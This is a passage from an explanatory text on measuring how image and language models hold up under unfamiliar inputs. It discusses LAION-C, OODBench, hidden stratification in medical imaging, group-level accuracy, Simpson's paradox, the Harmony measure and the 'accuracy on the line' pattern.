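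Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures fall into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. With 273 pictures per class, the full set has just over 130,000 images. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on it and tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. For comparison, 19 students sat in a darkened room, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They gave 11,400 answers in all. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, and EVA-G is the model with the highest overall score.

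| Distortion | What the software does | Average participant | Best participant | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
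| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, while one version of the much older ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier.

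EVA-G's lead comes from three of the six distortions. On the other three, it scores below the best participant. It is roughly level with the average participant on two of these and ten points above on the third, vertical lines. The time limit may also have lowered people's scores, and the models may have earned their points without recognising the object. At the strongest setting, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models got the answer from the background still visible.

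### The evidence that LAION-C is new

By the strict definition, almost any special test set is out-of-distribution. A set of only blurred photographs differs from the web, where only some photographs are blurred. Li and colleagues need the stronger claim that web-trained models were trained on few or no images with LAION-C's distortions. They offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from the web data than ImageNet-C is.

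The work on LAION-C began with a search of LAION, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. The search easily turned up pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions aren't novel, but showing that LAION-C's distortions are novel would take a search for mosaics and glitches. That search might well find similar images, because photo mosaics and glitch art are familiar genres online, and the code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch images.

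Models also score much lower on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that if models solve one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the harder test is probably further from the training data. But they chose the strengths of the distortions, and some scores are low by design because the strongest level was set so that either people or a standard image model would do no better than guessing. Difficulty also depends on more than how new a condition is. Practice doesn't help with a photograph too blurred to recognise, even if the blur is familiar, while ViT-H, a large model, got 88.2% on the checkerboard without special training, even though that condition was new.

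Li and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that better separates unfamiliarity from lost information. To check that the test was solvable, they trained ViT-H further on about 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the lines had preserved most of the information it needed, and lack of training on such images probably caused most of its earlier errors. Its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and the remaining errors may have occurred because the distortion destroyed too much of the picture. Even a large gain can't prove that the web data contained no such images, because it might have contained some, but too few. Li and colleagues also think the model probably learned to use cues that no person would use.

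The same experiment shows how easily a developer could prepare for LAION-C. Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from about 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Li and colleagues therefore ask others not to train on the distortions except for analysis. Their concern is reasonable, because Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), whom they cite, found that training methods designed to improve robustness worked well on ImageNet-C only because they altered images in ways similar to that benchmark's distortions.

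Their remaining evidence is a measure called the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the FID compares the features of two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average features, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The second compares the covariance matrices, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which measure how the features vary within each collection. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

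This avoids the circularity of using accuracy, but it compares whole collections and can't show whether LAION contains any mosaics. A test set of only black squares would be far from LAION even if LAION held thousands of black squares. There is also no distance at which a collection starts to count as new. The evidence makes it likely that web-trained models were trained on fewer images with LAION-C's distortions than with blur or compression, but it doesn't show that they were trained on none.

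### What artificial distortions stand for

LAION-C includes images made as mosaics of other photographs, which no ordinary camera produces. Li and colleagues accept this lack of realism because, if the web contains every realistic condition, a new one has to be unrealistic. They present LAION-C as a proxy for challenges that nobody has met yet.

Some of the distortions resemble real conditions. Shapes and stickers hide parts of an object, as leaves or a crowd might, and the checkerboard looks roughly like patchy shade. But it is hard to think of anything a user would see that looks like the vertical strokes.

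Comparing rankings gives some idea of how far results on one test carry over to the other. Li and colleagues compared how the two tests ranked 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66. If there were no ties, about 83% of pairs of models come in the same order on both tests. The tests evidently have something in common, but someone choosing between two models would get opposite answers from them about one time in six. Only results from real use could show which ranking better predicts how models handle new unexpected inputs.

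Realism and novelty conflict mainly for models trained on the web. For a hospital's tumour detector trained on images from one scanner, images from another scanner can be both realistic and new.

### How much training-data overlap matters

Finding training images that resemble the test images doesn't show how much a model's performance depends on them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by deleting the similar images and retraining CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the objects in ImageNet.

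LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of those drawings, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. Ordinary tests overlap with training data too, since ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 2.67% of its own validation images. A CLIP model trained on LAION got up to 69% of the duplicated drawings right, but 35% of those with no close counterpart. This gap doesn't show that duplication helped the model, because a typical drawing of a common object is both more likely to have a counterpart and easier to recognise.

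Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore made the web data no closer to the test than ImageNet is. For each test drawing *t*, they found its most similar image in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every web image *x* that was more similar to the drawing than that:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z) \text{ for any test drawing } t$$

The similarity *s* comes from comparing the features that another CLIP model produces for the two images. The rule removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%, from a collection of 201 million.

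CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when it was retrained without the close matches. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. The close matches therefore account for roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead, and something else in the larger and more varied data accounts for the rest.

The deletion removed a drawing of a dog that closely matched one in the test but left drawings of cats and chairs, so drawings were still not new to the model. Testing how CLIP handles drawings after training on none would mean removing every drawing, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no clear boundary for what counts as one. They ask whether a tattoo counts, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. They therefore do not claim to have measured true out-of-distribution performance. Li and colleagues, who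 cite this study and a 2024 successor, also accept that a rigorous measure of novelty would need a precise definition of both the training and the test domain.

The result also weakens one step in the argument for LAION-C. The blurred photographs in the web data show that a model could have been trained on blurred images, but they don't show how much of its ImageNet-C score depends on that training. To find out, someone would have to remove the blurred photographs and retrain the model.

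Specialised images can keep a test realistic without relying on everyday scenes. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a survey of methods for flagging unfamiliar images, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that exposure to supposedly unknown categories during training can inflate scores, and recommend pathology slides or satellite images instead. Such images are probably rarer in web data. But they also require specialised knowledge, so a model that copes well with change may still fail on them because it has never learned to read a tissue slide.

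### OODBench and selection by other models

Many developers keep their training data secret, so it can't be searched for similar images. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *OODBench* with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They looked instead for unusual objects in photographs of everyday scenes and streets. They counted an object as unusual if it had little to do with the main subject of the photograph or appeared in an abnormal form.

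CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that compares images with text, did most of the selecting. Each gave a score $S(x,c)$ for how well photograph *x* matched the name of category *c*. The software flagged a photograph and category as a candidate if either of these held:

$$S(x,c) < T \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(x,c) < \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c')$$

A model flagged a pair if the match was weaker than a threshold *T* or if some other category matched better. Pairs that both models flagged went into a hard set, and pairs that only one flagged went into an easier set. People then checked samples. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard. The items include questions about whether an object is in the picture and questions about whether it is absent, so that a model can't score well by always saying yes.

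Lin and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, all older than today's leading systems. Most lost 20% to 30% in accuracy on the hard set compared with familiar pairs. Several erred mainly by missing objects that were present. These models reported around 90% of the objects present in familiar pairs, but two of them, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, reported fewer than half in the hard set.

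The selection method alone produces some of this fall. For example, an exam might have 800 easy questions, which each student has a 95% chance of answering correctly, and 200 hard ones, where the chance is 40%. A typical student gets 84%. If we keep only the questions that two particular students both got wrong, about 74 remain on average, of which 72 are hard. A third student will get only about 41% of these right, even though they come from the same syllabus as the rest.

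CLIP and BLIP-2 correspond to the two students. The comparison set widens the gap further because Lin and colleagues formed it by removing the flagged pairs, leaving the pairs that both models matched easily.

They do have separate evidence for models with public training data. They estimated how often similar image-category pairs occurred in that data, and the overlap was below their 5% limit for 49 of 50 models. For closed models, they treat a significant fall in accuracy, similar in size to the fall for open models, as a sign that the pairs are out-of-distribution. This inference was already weak for LAION-C, and it is weaker here because they had picked the pairs for being hard for models. Asking the models to work step by step also raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for three model families, which suggests that at least some of the objects were hard to notice rather than unknown.

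OODBench is still useful as a collection of objects that several models overlook. The ten tested models did not choose the pairs, so their errors show weaknesses they share with CLIP and BLIP-2, which a company building a driving system would want to know about. But the 20% to 30% figure depends on the threshold and on which models selected the pairs, so it does not estimate how much accuracy a model loses when conditions change. A cleaner test would have people choose unusual objects without seeing any model's output, then compare accuracy on those objects with accuracy on ordinary objects of the same size and visibility.

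### Generalising from one test set

Each of these tests would matter less if a model that did well on one could be relied on to do well on the others. The Stanford study of more than 500 models gives the broadest evidence on this, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso and Karamadian, 2023) describes it in more detail. The models performed three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures.

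Besides accuracy and the flagging of unfamiliar images, the study measured how well models resist deliberate tampering and how well their stated confidence matches their results, which is called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 scans a 1% chance of showing a tumour, about ten of them will show one.

Adding edited copies of the training images, like many other changes, improved only one measure. It raised accuracy on slightly different images but did not clearly improve calibration or the flagging of very different images. CSET concluded from such results that developers may be able to improve the measures one at a time without harming the rest. Corso and Karamadian say only that designing for one measure does not necessarily constrain the others, and the heavy training against one attack that Kang and colleagues studied did constrain them. CSET also concluded that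 properties nobody measured, including performance in real use, may not have improved at all.

Pre-training was the main exception. It raised the study's combined reliability score by more than 10%, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar images. Pre-training on images paired with text worked best, though it also makes it hardest to establish that a test image is new. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test conditions, although the experiment with drawings suggests that close matches don't necessarily explain most of it.

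A score on blurred photographs supports a claim only about blurred photographs. To extend the claim to snow, a developer would need to show that the training change that raised the blur score also raised accuracy on snowy photographs the developer had not used to choose that change.

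## How an average hides failing groups and changing inputs

A robustness score can rise while accuracy on one group of inputs falls sharply, and it can stay level while accuracy falls on every group. Both can happen because, as stated earlier, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the inputs.

### A rising score and a failing group

Suppose a speech recogniser receives 10,000 recordings, 9,500 from adults and 500 from young children. Its developer then releases an update:

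| | Recordings | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,500 | 9,215 (97%) | 9,310 (98%) |
| Children | 500 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,415 (94.15%) | 9,460 (94.6%) |

The update raises the score by almost half a point, although the system now fails on 70% of the children's recordings instead of 60%. One percentage point equals 95 recordings among adults but only five among children, so a one-point gain for adults outweighs any loss of less than 19 points for children. A developer who always keeps the version with the higher score will keep this update.

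How badly could the system be doing on children if we knew only the score and their share of the recordings? Write *A* for overall accuracy, *p* for the group's share, *a* for the group's accuracy and *r* for the accuracy on everything else. Then

$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

For a given *A*, the group's accuracy is lowest when the system does as well as possible on everything else, and *r* can't exceed 1. Setting *r* to 1 and solving for *a* gives $(A - 1 + p)/p$. Accuracy can't be negative either, so

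$$\text{lowest possible group accuracy} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{A - 1 + p}{p}\right)$$

With *A* = 0.9415 and *p* = 0.05, the fraction is −0.17, so the lowest possible accuracy is zero. A score of 94.15% means 585 errors, so the system could get all 500 children's recordings wrong and only 85 of the adults' recordings. After the update there are 540 errors, which is still more than 500, so the bound is still zero.

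The bound is zero whenever the group's share of the inputs is no larger than the overall error rate, so a score of 94.15% guarantees nothing about a group that makes up less than 5.85% of the inputs. It guarantees at least 41.5% accuracy for a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, and 88.3% for one that makes up half. The overall score would have to reach 99.5% to guarantee 90% accuracy for the children in this example.

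This is a worst case, not an estimate, because a score of 94.15% is also compatible with perfect accuracy on children. Narrowing the range requires scoring the children's recordings separately. Researchers call reporting results by group disaggregated evaluation, and it needs enough inputs from each group. The children's 40% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 recordings, but about 18 points with 30 recordings.

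### Hidden stratification in medical images

People can count a group separately only if they know it exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when a medical label covers several visibly different kinds of case. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or at its edge. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups like these within a dataset.

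Their best-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. The team examined a neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

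The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to an earlier published result. But a radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, and 80% of the cases had one. (If all three figures used the same healthy X-rays for comparison, those shares would give about 0.91 overall and not 0.87, so the calculations may have differed in some way.)

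The network had probably learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. The link between the two is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in some other setting. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared X-rays with and without drains rather than erasing drains from the images, so other differences between treated and untreated patients may also have contributed. Either way, the network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a miss is more dangerous because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

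Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a smaller gap in a network that detects hip fractures. The network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. It missed about 12 fractures, four of them subtle, so the subtle 6% of fractures accounted for about a third of the misses. The bound is more useful here because the overall score is high. Even if all 12 misses had been subtle, the network would have detected 68% of that group.

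A failing group can be large. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal images. The network's AUC on them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. This gap was partly due to the labels, because the dataset's creators had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this failure was unlikely to matter to patients, since the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Someone who knows the setting therefore has to judge how serious a gap between groups is.

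Hospital records reveal only some of the failing groups. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), researchers usually divide their results by recorded attributes, which misses groups that differ in unrecorded properties of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that failures don't always match the information most readily available to developers.

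### Two false-news detectors with the same average

A headline score can also ignore groups that are labeled in the dataset. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, compared EGMD, the detector they propose, with two earlier designs. These programs use a social media post's text and picture to judge whether it is false news. One of the paper's datasets, Weibo21, has 9,074 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, sorted into nine subjects.

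| Subject | Share of posts | DAMMFND | EGMD | MMDFND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 28.8% | 90.76% | 90.80% | 87.20% |
| Entertainment | 15.9% | 95.41% | 91.28% | 91.95% |
| Finance | 14.6% | 88.46% | 92.75% | 89.13% |
| Health | 11.0% | 88.89% | 91.38% | 88.79% |
| Politics | 9.4% | 93.94% | 90.38% | 87.50% |
| Disaster | 8.5% | 93.18% | 89.66% | 89.66% |
| Education | 5.4% | 93.55% | 95.35% | 86.05% |
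| Military | 3.7% | 86.96% | 94.74% | 97.37% |
| Science | 2.6% | 94.12% | 96.43% | 75.00% |
| All posts | | 91.58% | 91.63% | 88.65% |

DAMMFND and EGMD have almost the same overall accuracy, but DAMMFND is worst on Military posts, at 86.96%, and EGMD is worst on Disaster posts, at 89.66%. EGMD's lead of nearly 8 points on Military posts adds only 0.3 points to its average because there are so few of them. DAMMFND's lead of 4 points on Entertainment posts adds more than twice as much to its average. MMDFND gets a quarter of Science posts wrong, but getting them all right would raise its average by only 0.65 points.

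The figures for the smallest subjects are uncertain, though. Weibo21 has only 339 Military posts. If a tenth of them were in the test set, each one would change the score by about 3 points, which is more than the 2.7-point gap between the two worst subjects. Feng and colleagues averaged five runs, which evens out chance differences in training but doesn't add posts to the dataset.

Even a subject's accuracy is an average, because it combines true and false posts. In Weibo21, 76% of Disaster posts are false, so a program that labeled them all false would score 76% on that subject while rejecting every true report. Feng and colleagues therefore also measured how far each subject's rates of false alarms and missed fakes were from the overall rates, and added up the differences. The total was 0.93 for DAMMFND and 0.54 for EGMD, a much clearer difference than the difference in their averages.

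To test whether a shortage of training examples explained the weak results, Feng and colleagues built a version of the dataset in which every subject has between 1,282 and 1,627 posts. EGMD's total fell to 0.34, but DAMMFND's hardly changed. DAMMFND's worst subject became Health, at 85.0%, even though Health had gained about 500 posts. The share of Military posts that were false also fell from 65% to 24%, so the number of posts wasn't the only change. Still, the experiment suggests that evening out the group sizes won't make every detector equally accurate across subjects.

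Language models have a related problem with rare facts. Training reduces a model's average error in predicting text, so a fact that appears twice affects the model far less than one that appears a million times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research in which larger models and more data raised average performance but left persistent failures on rare knowledge. In one study it describes, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases that patients had, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms and signs. Newer models may do better on rare knowledge, but a higher average score would not show whether they do.

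### Harmony

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) proposed a measure called Harmony, meant to show when an average represents its parts badly. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that a model performs evenly across the subjects in a benchmark.

The calculation starts by sorting the questions into groups. For each pair of questions, software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and it puts questions with similar probabilities together. It tries every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeps the number that separates them best. Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in group *i*, $a_i$ the model's accuracy on that group and $\mu$ its overall accuracy. Each group then receives a weight

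$$p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

A group's weight is large if it has many questions and an accuracy close to the average. The number *b* determines how quickly the weight shrinks as a group's accuracy moves away from the average. It depends on how spread out the group accuracies are, with a minimum of 0.02. For *k* groups, Harmony measures how evenly the weights are distributed:

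$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

(The published formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) *H* is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families, and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, cutting between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with larger cuts where Harmony was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount. The general pattern held when they removed the same fraction from every benchmark.

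The experiment shows that some scores depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the benchmark's makers included. The score after pruning isn't necessarily better. If doctors mostly ask the kind of question that is most common in PubMedQA, the original score may be closer to the accuracy they would see.

Larger models did not reliably have higher Harmony. Harmony tended to fall with size in the Qwen and Llama families but rise in Gemma and OLMo. In two OLMo models, Harmony rose during most of training, meaning performance became more even, while overall accuracy changed only slightly.

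A low value can have two causes, however, and a high value can be misleading. The following table applies the formula to benchmarks with only two groups:

| Group shares | Group accuracies | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 97% and 97% | 1.00 |
| 50% and 50% | 97% and 40% | 1.00 |
| 95% and 5% | 97% and 97% | 0.29 |
| 95% and 5% | 97% and 94% | 0.08 |
| 95% and 5% | 97% and 40% | 0.08 |

In the third row, the model is equally accurate on both groups, so the average matches the accuracy on each. Harmony is low only because one group is much larger. In the second row, the average of 68.5% is far from the accuracy on either group, but the two accuracies are equally far from it, so the groups get equal weights. The last two rows have the same value because *b* grows with the gap between the groups and cancels it out.

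These are extreme cases, and the cancellation is less exact with more groups. But the calculation allows two groups, and unequal shares lower Harmony with any number of groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that Harmony reflects both group sizes and differences in performance, and they present it as a complement to group results. A low value is a good reason to look at each group's accuracy, which is still worth checking when the value is high.

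### Simpson's paradox

So far, each group's share of the inputs has stayed the same. When those shares change, the overall score can stay level or even rise while accuracy falls in every group.

Suppose a company uses a program to read invoices. Printed invoices are easier for it to read than handwritten ones. Over a year, more suppliers switch to printing, while the program gets worse at reading both kinds.

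| | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 70% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Handwritten | 30% | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| All invoices | | 84.5% | | 84.6% |

A manager who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that nothing has happened. To see what did happen, write $w_g$ and $a_g$ for a group's share and accuracy before the change, and $w'_g$ and $a'_g$ for the same quantities afterwards. The change in overall accuracy then has two parts:

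$$A' - A = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(a'_g - a_g)}_{\text{change within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,a'_g}_{\text{change in shares}}$$

The first part, the change in score if the mix of invoices had stayed the same, is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−5) = −3.6 points. The second part, the change from replacing hard invoices with easy ones, is 0.1 × 92 − 0.1 × 55 = +3.7 points. The two parts add up to a rise of 0.1 points.

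The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Using the new shares for the first part and the old accuracies for the second gives −3.4 and +3.5 instead. Both versions add up to the same total and lead to the same conclusion, that the program got worse and the work got easier. (A later section covers statistical methods for explaining a change when there are many groups or nobody has labelled them.)

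Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It can happen only if the groups' shares of the inputs change, because with fixed shares a fall in every group must lower the average. A program may also improve on both kinds of invoice but score lower overall because the company starts sending it many more handwritten ones, and the company may then abandon a useful update.

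### Errors that offset each other

An update to a system, like a perturbation, can change individual answers without changing the score. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks both before and after an update, but now fails 15 that it used to complete and completes 15 that it used to fail. The outcome has changed for 30 tasks, and it could change for as many as 40 with the same score if all 20 failures became successes and 20 successes became failures.

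A company that uses the agent every day will notice the difference. Its staff have learned which tasks they can hand over and which they need to check. After the update, they are relying on the agent for 15 tasks it now fails, and they may still be doing 15 others by hand that it can now do.

A physics test in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' paper provides an example, though it compares two models of different sizes rather than one model before and after an update. Qwen3-4B scored 58.8% and the larger Qwen3-8B scored 57.8%, or 60 and 59 correct answers out of 102. The larger model got one more question right in each of three topics: quantum mechanics, classical physics, and a mixed group of physical phenomena. But it got one fewer right in thermodynamics and three fewer in special relativity, where it scored 50.0% against the smaller model's 71.4%. The one-point difference in the averages therefore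 hides at least seven questions that only one of the models got right, and possibly more that cancelled out within a topic. With only 14 questions on relativity, the result doesn't show that the larger model is worse at the subject.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out even within a single measurement. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that when companies and researchers use a language model to simulate survey answers, the simulation can match the population average and be wrong about every group in it. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 30% of renters support a policy, and there are equal numbers of each. A model that predicts 50% support in both groups gets the overall figure right but is off by 20 points for each group.

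Errors can cancel out in any score that compares totals or averages. A program that counts animals in aerial photographs, for example, might miss 50 in woodland and count 50 rocks as animals on open ground, yet report the correct total for the whole park. This can't happen with a plain share of correct outputs, because every wrong output lowers the share.

### Frozen test sets

Many developers test every version of a system on the same inputs, which protects them from Simpson's paradox. If the invoice company had kept a test set with 70% printed and 30% handwritten invoices, and the program had lost the same accuracy on it, the score would have fallen from 84.5% to 80.9%. The company would have noticed the fall and known that the mix of invoices hadn't caused it.

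A frozen test set can't reflect changes in how people use the system. If the system is deterministic and doesn't change, its score will stay the same whatever happens outside the test. A program that scored 87% on last year's foggy photographs of road signs will still score 87% on them after the city redesigns its signs.

An answer key that nobody updates can even favor the wrong system. In the earlier example of the pharmacy that changed its Sunday hours, the outdated test will mark a voice assistant right for giving the old closing time and wrong for giving the new one. Badhe and colleagues list events after the end of a model's training data as one kind of rare knowledge, and note that models often give outdated information about them. A test written at about the same time as the training data won't expose this weakness, because its answers are out of date in the same way.

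The system itself may also change. Kutzner and colleagues note that companies update their models without notice, so evidence that a model works soon goes out of date. They recommend recording the model version and the date of access. Rerunning a frozen test can reveal an update if it changes the outputs for the inputs in that test. Detecting a change in use requires new inputs, preferably a random sample of recent ones with freshly checked answers. A developer who has both can tell whether the system, its use, or both have changed.

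### When the average is the right number

Someone could defend the average when every error does equal harm and each group makes up the same share of the test as it does of actual use. The total expected harm is then the number of inputs multiplied by the error rate and the harm per error, regardless of which inputs the system gets wrong. On this view, the speech recogniser's update is a real improvement because it produces 45 fewer errors per 10,000 recordings.

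A company should install the update if it pays someone the same amount to fix each bad transcript and wants only to minimise that bill. But a modest departure from either condition can change the decision.

The update prevents 95 errors on adults' recordings and causes 50 more on children's. If an error on a child's recording is more than 1.9 times as harmful as one on an adult's (95 divided by 50), the update does more harm than good. Much larger differences in harm are common in medicine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so mistakes are often most harmful in the rarer group.

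Each group's share of the recordings matters just as much. The update adds 1 point for adults and takes away 10 for children, so it lowers the overall score once children make up more than about 9% of recordings. They make up 5% in the test, but a company that sold the product to schools would pass 9% almost immediately.

The chest X-rays fail on both counts. Missing an untreated pneumothorax is far worse than missing one that doctors are already treating, and the 80% share of patients with drains comes from an archive of past patients. A hospital looking for new cases in its emergency department would see few patients with drains, since doctors insert them after diagnosis. For that use, 0.77 is a better guide than 0.87, even if the hospital cares only about the average.

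Even when both conditions hold, the average measures only the total harm from errors, not who is harmed. A child who uses the speech recogniser after the update gets a wrong transcript 70% of the time, and the slightly better transcripts that adults now get don't help that child. People disagree about how to weigh a large loss for a few against a small gain for many. Some testers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a stated list of groups, alongside the average or in place of it.

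## Why the best average model can be the wrong choice for some inputs

A developer choosing among several models usually keeps the one with the highest average accuracy. Large experiments in 2020 and 2021 suggested that this also works for unfamiliar inputs, because the models that did best on ordinary test data usually did best on unfamiliar data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern can hold for a whole test set but reverse on a large part of it, where models with higher accuracy on ordinary data do worse.

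### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 204 ImageNet classifiers on a shifted test set against their accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images, with one point per classifier. One such shifted set was ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. The standard models all scored lower on ImageNetV2, but their points lay almost exactly on a rising line.

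Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and looked for it elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on two test sets. The table gives some of their results. R² measures how well a line fits the points, and is 1 when every point lies on it.

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
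|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras | 66 (pre-trained) | 0.881 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or its amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

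These fits use transformed accuracies. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes has to break down somewhere. Miller and colleagues therefore stretched both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, and has no upper or lower limit. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on this scale, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10. With Acc₀ for ordinary accuracy and Acc₁ for accuracy on the shifted set, as before, the pattern is

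$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_1) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_0) + b$$

where *a* and *b* are the same for every model. The points lay much closer to a line after this transformation. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, a similar transform.)

Part of the explanation may be that a shift mainly adds hard inputs. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured how uncertain a collection of networks was about each CIFAR-10 picture. Confusing pictures were more common in the shifted sets and accounted for most of the fall in accuracy. If roughly the same pictures are hard for different models, the models' accuracies will fall in a regular pattern.

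### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a model's distance above it can serve as a robustness score. Taori and colleagues called this effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{Acc}_1 - \beta(\text{Acc}_0)$$

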